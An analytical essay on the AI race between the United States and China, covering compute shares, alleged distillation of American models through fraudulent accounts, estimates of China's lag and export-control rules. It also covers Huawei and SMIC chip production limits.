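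So far, the state has encouraged competition. In August 2025 China's planning agency promised more support for private "dark horses", according to Fortune (2025). In an unconfirmed transcript translated by Momentum Works, a consultancy, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained to investors that China's resources are "spread thin" because far too many companies are building foundation models, while only about three American companies do so. He said he expects three or four of the Chinese companies to survive. DeepSeek reportedly has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Moonshot had to piece together compute from several cloud companies to develop Kimi K3, Semafor reports.

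American compute has become more concentrated, as the AI Futures Project expected. Epoch AI found in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole, though the leading laboratories still used less than half of the total.

The forecast of a three-to-six-month lag has nevertheless held up quite well, since estimates from autumn 2026 run from two to seven months. But the group thought China would stay close by narrowing the compute gap between the leading projects to less than two to one. That didn't happen, and Chinese companies stayed just as close with far less compute than the group had forecast. Either compute matters less than the group believed, or followers have found ways to make up for the lack of it.

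### If the models were equally good

Lennart Heim wrongly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but he thought America's advantage in compute would matter even if they did. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make an excellent product, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each and has less capacity to try new products.

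Heim compares the copies of a model that a country can run to remote employees doing mental work. A country with ten times as much compute can employ ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. He puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one, although the shares he gives, 77% for the United States and 12% for China, come to about six to one.

America's lead in computing power would not prevent China from taking the lead in models, because that depends only on whose models are best. But it would make China's lead harder to sustain. A company with more computing power can serve more customers, which earns it more money to spend on the next model, and it can run more copies of its models to do research.

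Chinese developers can partly get around their shortage of computing power. Most of their models are open-weight, so people abroad can run copies on their own chips. But those copies do little for China's own economy, and their maker may earn nothing from them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells closed models that compete with the open ones, suggests that a shortage of chips for serving users is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

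Heim also warned that a shortage of chips would hurt more as training runs grew. He estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips would take about 300,000 Huawei chips, use more electricity and require much harder engineering. If Liang is right that DeepSeek can't train a model as large as the biggest American ones, the shortage now limits the size of individual models as well as the number of copies that can run.

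### What Chinese executives say about the shortage

Liang reportedly told investors that every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications is ultimately due to compute. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute, and hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months.

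We should treat these remarks with some caution. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript either, although people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports about it (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The company wanted money partly for more compute, so Liang had a reason to present compute as the main problem. He had less reason to exaggerate the lag, though his estimate of it is about twice most outside estimates.

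In the transcript, Liang also attributed part of the gap to causes other than compute. Asked about the later stages of training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality data that people have to label, and that American companies were ahead because they had started earlier. He said neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could catch up, and he expected Chinese companies to have largely solved the problem within a year. He also said that DeepSeek's research on how models could keep learning after training needs ideas more than chips.

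Other Chinese developers still want more advanced chips but have reorganized their work to manage without them, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a visit to an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The shortage also takes up engineering time, because developers have to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

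In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, announced Kimi K3. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind noted the timing and argued that export controls, huge investments in data centers and much of the Western debate rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgment can greatly reduce the compute it needs to build a frontier model, even if it lacks the resources to serve one.

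Kimi K3 showed how far a small company could get, but it was still months behind the best American models, so it didn't prove SemiAnalysis wrong. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, conceded that a very talented team and strong research had made up for much of Moonshot's lack of compute. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot may have had more compute than the export controls suggest.

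Chinese laboratories have put a lot of effort into saving compute. Kimi K3 sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts. A model also has to store a record of the text it has read, which takes up scarce memory, and consult it for every new token. DeepSeek compressed this record, while Moonshot partly replaced it with a running summary of fixed size. State of the Future's *The Once and Future Kimi* calls such methods the inevitable result of a shortage of compute. Liang similarly argues that American companies are worse at controlling costs because they don't have to.

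But the shortage did not always make Chinese models more efficient than American ones. In a 2024 interview, available in English on MR Online, Liang estimated that China's best models needed twice as much compute and twice as much data as the world's best to get equal results, or four times the resources. DeepSeek's success also cost more than the famous $6 million figure suggested. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the true cost at about $1.6 billion. The project attributes the success largely to the many chips DeepSeek had bought before the controls tightened.

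Epoch AI considers whether a shortage of compute might also make developers bolder. A laboratory with little compute has a strong incentive to gamble on an unusual method that could save a lot of it, while a laboratory that spends far more on each training run has more to lose if the method fails. But the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, says Chinese researchers are experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to invent the next approach.

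### Do the savings spread to richer rivals?

A more efficient method narrows the gap only if the other side doesn't use it too. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one. If the Chinese company invents a method that gets 2.5 times as much out of every chip, its disadvantage falls from tenfold to fourfold. Once the American company adopts the method, the disadvantage is tenfold again, although both now have better models.

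American companies can copy Chinese methods quite easily, because Chinese laboratories publish their weights and often explain how they built their models. Chinese laboratories have a harder time learning from American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much less, but methods spread in that direction too. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers change jobs, and that outsiders can learn a lot by reading papers and using a rival's model. It thinks this is why all the leading companies are within about a year of each other.

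Copying takes time, so a new method can give its inventor a temporary advantage. Epoch AI notes that even a laboratory that understood a rival's method immediately might need about three months for a new training run. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, so the laboratory with more compute gains more from them, even if a rival invented them.

Epoch concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let them. It guesses that the ratio between American and Chinese compute has changed little and that this explains why the gap between their models has been fairly stable. If so, China can stay a few months behind with far fewer chips. To overtake the United States, it would need either years of faster compute growth than America's or a series of large efficiency gains that American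 companies were slow to copy.

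## How much does Chinese progress depend on American models and chips?

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier partly by using American technology. About two-thirds of their computing power comes from foreign chips, nearly all of them American designs, and several laboratories have reportedly trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. According to the best-known estimate, China would trail by about 13 months without distillation, instead of six or seven. The estimate is plausible but depends heavily on an uncertain growth rate.

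### How a follower gains from a leader

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute, because most attempts at a hard problem fail. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now devote more than half of their computing resources to such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

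Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's successful solutions and skip much of the trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Developers often use distillation legitimately, to make cheaper versions of their own models. They also use strong models to clean training data and grade weaker models' work, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which a model processes a lot of text to produce a small amount of good training data.

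Ideas also spread as researchers change jobs and gossip. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others try harder to work out how. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months. It also cites reasoning models, roughly estimating that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for o1.

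Followers also save money by buying training material a few months late. ChinaTalk suggests they might pay a tenth of the original price for datasets and for practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

Followers still have to do a lot of research themselves. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests they can't learn everything they need from others. Some American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model.

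### What American companies allege

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on programming tasks in which a model works on its own. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time.

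Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is far more than the 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to refine R1.

The campaigns that Anthropic described in September were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as the earlier ones, they contained between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with the roughly 35 trillion that Meituan used to train its LongCat 2.0 model.

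We can't tell how many of these tokens ended up in training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests. It says that Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and research model designs. That work isn't distillation, but it also depends on an American model.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made similar allegations two days before Anthropic's September report. They named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

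The White House also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with distilled data and with banned American chips in Thailand, an accusation Froman (2026) discusses in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The timing limits how much the 23 million exchanges could have contributed. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so it collected some of them too late. A large training run takes about three months, so even the exchanges from May could probably have helped only with the later stages. But Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, among other companies, in February, and Moonshot could have used older data from the start of training.

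Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute, to its list of accused companies. Fudan University (2026) argues that an April White House memo on distillation was meant to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, aligned with American interests.

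Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Still, distillation being common doesn't rebut the charge that these companies used fraudulent accounts to distill a competitor's model. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think training on American models is wrong, because American companies built those models from internet text they took for free.

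### Where the 13 months come from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute, which accounts for the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured.

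Converting compute into months requires a growth rate for effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. If the effective compute behind the best models grows G-fold a year, a developer with R times less compute than the leader trails by

months = 12 × ln(R)/ln(G).

A 16-fold difference in compute (R = 16) amounts to a 13-month lag if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (G ≈ 13). It would grow that fast if, for example, developers used 4.3 times as much compute each year and their methods became three times as efficient. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of compute, halving it takes four times as much compute, four being the square root of 16. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

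Other writers assume slower growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which puts G between 3.2 and 10. For different growth rates, the table shows the lead that a 16-fold advantage should give, how many months of that lead China must have made up if it is seven months behind, and how many times its actual compute China would have needed to get that close through compute alone.

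| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Expected American lead | Months China has made up | Equivalent increase in China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 23 | 8.4-fold |
| 5-fold | 21 months | 14 | 6.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 7 | 4.2-fold |
| 13-fold | 13 months | 6 | 3.6-fold |
| 20-fold | 11 months | 4 | 2.8-fold |
| 30-fold | 10 months | 3 | 2.2-fold |

Estimates of distillation's value in months depend heavily on G, so the claim that it is worth six months is fragile. The equivalent estimate in compute varies less, and it roughly matches Epoch AI's guess that distillation makes compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. One of Epoch's examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training method, so it accounts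 for at most a sixfold saving there.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If the American advantage is sevenfold, as Epoch's estimates of national compute suggest, 13-fold growth implies a lead of nine months, of which China has made up two. If the true lag is nine months because American companies hold back their best models, China has made up four of IFP's 13 months.

China may also have made up some of the months in other ways, such as buying cheaper data or doing better research. But the formula may understate how much China depends on the United States. It assumes that Chinese developers' methods are always as efficient as American ones, but Chinese developers learned some of those methods from American laboratories. If they had needed to invent reasoning models themselves, for instance, they might have fallen further behind than their shortage of compute implies.

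### Could Chinese laboratories manage without distillation?

Training the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without, would show how much distillation helps. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep secret. ChinaTalk observes that China seems closest to the United States in programming by AI agents, which is also what the largest distillation campaigns targeted. Distillation could explain that strength, but so could Chinese developers putting most of their effort into the most profitable skill.

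*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the big leaps in capability come from reinforcement learning, which each laboratory has to do itself. The essay also points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, and suggests that laboratories there prefer distillation, as Zyphra does, because it is much cheaper than managing people.

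But the starting point and the leaps are hard to separate. A model learns from reinforcement learning only when some of its attempts succeed, so one that starts better can learn from harder problems. A laboratory that couldn't distill would have to pay experts for examples or use more compute on failed attempts. It might reach the same level, but later.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress, citing the original methods that Chinese laboratories have published. Lambert judged the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February to be "very mixed". IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories would be only 13 months behind with a sixteenth of the compute and no distillation, which is compatible with these judgments because the laboratories would need to be very good to manage that. In *Responding to AI Distillation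 Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions, while CNAS thinks they already know enough to act.

Some companies may need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that start-ups distill because they lack data, while the technology giants can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the giants of distillation when the article appeared, but it has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it has identified. Companies with plenty of data can evidently still be tempted to distill.

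ByteDance provides some of the best evidence that distillation matters. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distill other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much distillation helps his competitors.

### American chips in Chinese hands

Chinese laboratories' dependence on American chips is easier to measure. By ChinaTalk's count, imported, smuggled and rented chips supply 68% of China's compute. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of it at the end of 2027.

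Some of the chips China imports legally were designed for purposes other than AI. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the export-control limits.

Estimates of smuggling have risen sharply. In April 2025, Heim wrote that even the highest estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips, but ChinaTalk's count for 2026 includes the equivalent of 450,000 smuggled H100s. Known cases account for only a small part of that. One network moved, or tried to move, chips worth at least $160 million, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

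Renting was the largest source of American chips for Chinese companies, and American rules allowed it until November 2026. Tencent arranged to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. Their suitcases each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the trained model.

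IFP's conversion of compute into months of lag gives a rough idea of how much these chips matter. If China lost all the chips it rents, its compute would fall by just over a third. That would eventually add two months to its lag if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and a little over three months if it grows fivefold. If China had only the chips it makes itself, the lag would grow by five months at the faster rate and more than eight at the slower one. Foreign chips may therefore matter about as much as distillation.

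### The curbs of autumn 2026

The US government began to act on distillation in late April, when a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that distill American models without permission, and the White House published its memo.

The AI companies' own measures probably mattered more at first. By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were hiding their models' full reasoning from customers and screening requests for signs of distillation. Anthropic reported early evidence that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. The measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, so the company presumably thinks distillation does it real harm.

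Anthropic expects people to find ways around the new safeguards. The companies also can't hide everything useful, because customers have to receive the programs they pay for. A Chinese laboratory can run such a program to see whether it works and then train on it. ChinaTalk therefore expects programming, where China has probably benefited most, to be especially hard to protect.

The Commerce Department's November 16 rule on renting requires a license above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power used in export rules. Linked sites count together, so companies can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster across connected buildings, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American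 companies that report on their use.

The limit on remote access equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the equivalent as about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. That is very little for training a frontier model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 750 of them would need just over a year for a training run as large as LongCat 2.0's. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries.

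Nvidia had already told data center operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

There were some early signs of an effect. By late November Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centers in Asia had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new barriers to distillation. But the rule has not taken full effect yet, because operators who already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

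The effect on models will take longer to show. Chinese laboratories typically release their equivalent of a new American model four to six months later, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. So if they have had much less fresh data since October, the first clearly weaker models might appear in spring 2027. In May, Anthropic argued that closing the loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's 13 months, plus two or three for the rented chips, is within that range, but a lead that long would require the curbs to work almost perfectly.

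### Why copying narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it

A follower has more to copy when it is further behind. Suppose Chinese laboratories would progress at s₀ times the American speed without copying, and each month of lag adds k to that figure. With a lag of g months, their relative speed is

s = s₀ + kg.

The lag stops changing when s = 1, which happens at g = (1 − s₀)/k. If s₀ is 0.8 and k is 0.029, the lag settles at about seven months. A follower that starts 14 months behind initially moves at 1.2 times the leader's speed, but it slows down as it gets closer and never catches up, so extending the early trend would wrongly predict that it overtakes the leader. Curbs that halved k would double the settled lag to about 14 months. More copying would shrink the lag but could not bring it to zero while s₀ is below 1. To overtake American laboratories, Chinese ones would have to progress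 faster through their own efforts.

In DeepSeek's experiments, models distilled from R1 scored lower than R1 itself. The largest distilled Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a set of science questions, against 71.5%. The smallest scored 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than they do in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, similarly qualified his warning, describing products that appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", as ASIS International reports.

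A student can still surpass its teacher if its developer keeps training it after distillation. Reinforcement learning may find solutions the teacher never produced, and a developer might combine one American model's strength in programming with another's in mathematics. Copying also saves compute that a lab can use for its own research, and a follower close behind needs only a modest breakthrough to take the lead. In the formula, all of these would raise s₀. Copying may therefore help set up a flip, but the follower still has to add something the leader doesn't have.

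Some Chinese executives worry that copying American models makes it harder for China to progress alone. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who said some laboratories distilled Claude to save time instead of building their own infrastructure. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. Zhang Yiming gave staff a similar reason for ByteDance's ban on distillation, according to the Chinese technology publication LatePost, though The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Unlike start-ups such as Moonshot, ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it earns money from its other businesses. If its models catch up anyway, they will be better evidence of how fast China can progress alone than any model trained on Claude's answers.

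## When could China make enough advanced chips of its own?

Many forecasts that China will take the lead after 2030 assume that by then it will make advanced chips in large numbers. Some analysts expect China to make enough for its own market by 2028. Making enough to match American computing power is much harder, and China is very unlikely to do so by 2030.

### What limits production

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cut the wafer into dies. The finer the printing, the more transistors fit on each die and the more calculations it can do. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, whose light has a longer wavelength. To print details finer than this light normally allows, SMIC builds up each pattern in several passes, which is slow and expensive and makes errors more likely.

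SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found SMIC's circuits were getting denser but remained significantly less efficient than those of foreign chipmakers.

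Yield, the share of dies that work, is also much lower in China. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC on a similar process. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Large dies therefore suffer most. In Epoch's example, a defect rate that spares 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimeters would spare only 12% of AI dies measuring 800. This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950. It has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the previous chip, the Ascend 910C, had two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

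Memory is the tightest limit for now, according to both Epoch and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). An AI chip constantly fetches a model's parameters from memory, and the best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung delivered seven million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, and estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips this year with memory from several sources.

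| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The slower memory in the 950PR is good enough for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It is less suited to writing the answer, because the chip then has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

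### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table gives Epoch's figures for 2026, with H100-equivalents based on peak speed.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed (trillion 4-bit calculations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB a second | 8 TB a second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
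| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

The 950DT has about half the peak speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed to grow from nearly sevenfold now to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack, mostly with copper wire. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips in 16 racks, using 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Distant chips in a system that large can't all exchange data at full speed, so its performance will depend on software that keeps closely related work on neighboring chips.

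Linking chips doesn't make up for a shortage of parts. To match the peak speed of 72 B300s, Huawei would need 486 Ascend 950DTs. Together, these contain about three times as much processor silicon and 3.4 times as much high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of.

The systems also use more power. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on older Ascends, needs 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, though the data center's figure also includes servers and networking. Cunningham estimates that the newer 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token as the 910C, and about as much as Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300. One GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs when serving users, and of eight to ten in training, where raw speed matters more.

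Software adds to Nvidia's advantage. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than a decade later, and developers often complain about its bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sent engineers to help when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's.

### Where the 4% and 2% come from

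In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire. He multiplied each company's likely chip output by the chips' advertised performance, and considered two scenarios for Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
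| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Anthropic quoted the high case without saying so, even though the median case would have supported its argument better. In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% in 2027. Huawei makes more chips each year in both cases, but its share still falls because Nvidia's production also grows and Nvidia's chips improve much faster.

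McGuire has a stake in this debate. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and he wrote the analysis to argue against selling H200s to China. But Epoch modeled Huawei's memory supply itself and also estimated the company's 2026 output at just below 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6%.

Other analysts expect more chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 in 2025, twice McGuire's median. They calculated that it could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Five million 910Cs would have about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce this year. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies together to ship 2.1 million AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market. That share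 is much higher than 4% partly because DIGITIMES counts weak and strong chips equally.

Including other companies would widen the US lead. McGuire estimated that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, could add about 12% to Huawei's computing power, while Google's own chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

### How quickly production could grow

Chinese chipmakers want to increase their output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one or two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei reported these targets in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The starting point is uncertain, because Patel and colleagues had forecast that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027.

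Even 20,000 wafers a month could supply six million chips a year, four times what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies, and if 35% of them work, each wafer yields enough working dies for about 25 chips. This supports the view that memory is Huawei's main constraint. But Huawei can't have all of SMIC's capacity, because SMIC also makes phone processors and 15 Chinese AI chip companies are competing for it (Liang and Li 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Chan (2026) told Congress that manufacturing capacity was China's main bottleneck in the near term, which may well be true for Huawei's smaller rivals.

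SMIC is also having trouble equipping its factories. In early 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that some machines it had bought might stand idle that year because it hadn't been able to get the supporting equipment. SMIC's third-quarter revenue still reached a record $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Zhao credited demand for AI-related products such as controllers and specialty memory, so the record revenue is little indication of how many AI processors SMIC can make.

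China's HBM production is growing quickly from a very low base. The memory maker CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. From these numbers, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of Nvidia's output. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese developers now use foreign chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. At the estimated 2028 rate, Huawei would need about two years to replace them.

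CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Its stock market debut in 2026 valued it at roughly 500 billion yuan, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China would make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

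Some analysts are more optimistic about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that Chinese AI chips will become self-sustaining in 2027 or 2028 and that Chinese memory will reach an advanced HBM generation in 2028. Bernstein Research expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. But even if domestic suppliers met all their demand, Chinese companies could still have far less compute than American companies, which McGuire found were investing seven times as much in AI data centers.

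Finer circuits would require EUV. Chan, citing a Reuters report, said that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine but that commercial use was probably years away. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. SMIC has begun testing the first Chinese-made immersion DUV machine. If the machine works well, SMIC will depend less on ASML but will still need several passes to print its finest circuits.

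Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It plans to first use the method in an AI chip in 2030, and by 2031 to fit as many transistors over each square millimeter as TSMC's upcoming 1.4-nanometer process will. Export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to bond the layers. Yield is a bigger obstacle, because both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch's earlier example, about half of stacks made from two phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of those made from two 800-square-millimeter dies would. Nvidia is expected to start stacking in 2028, with finer circuits.

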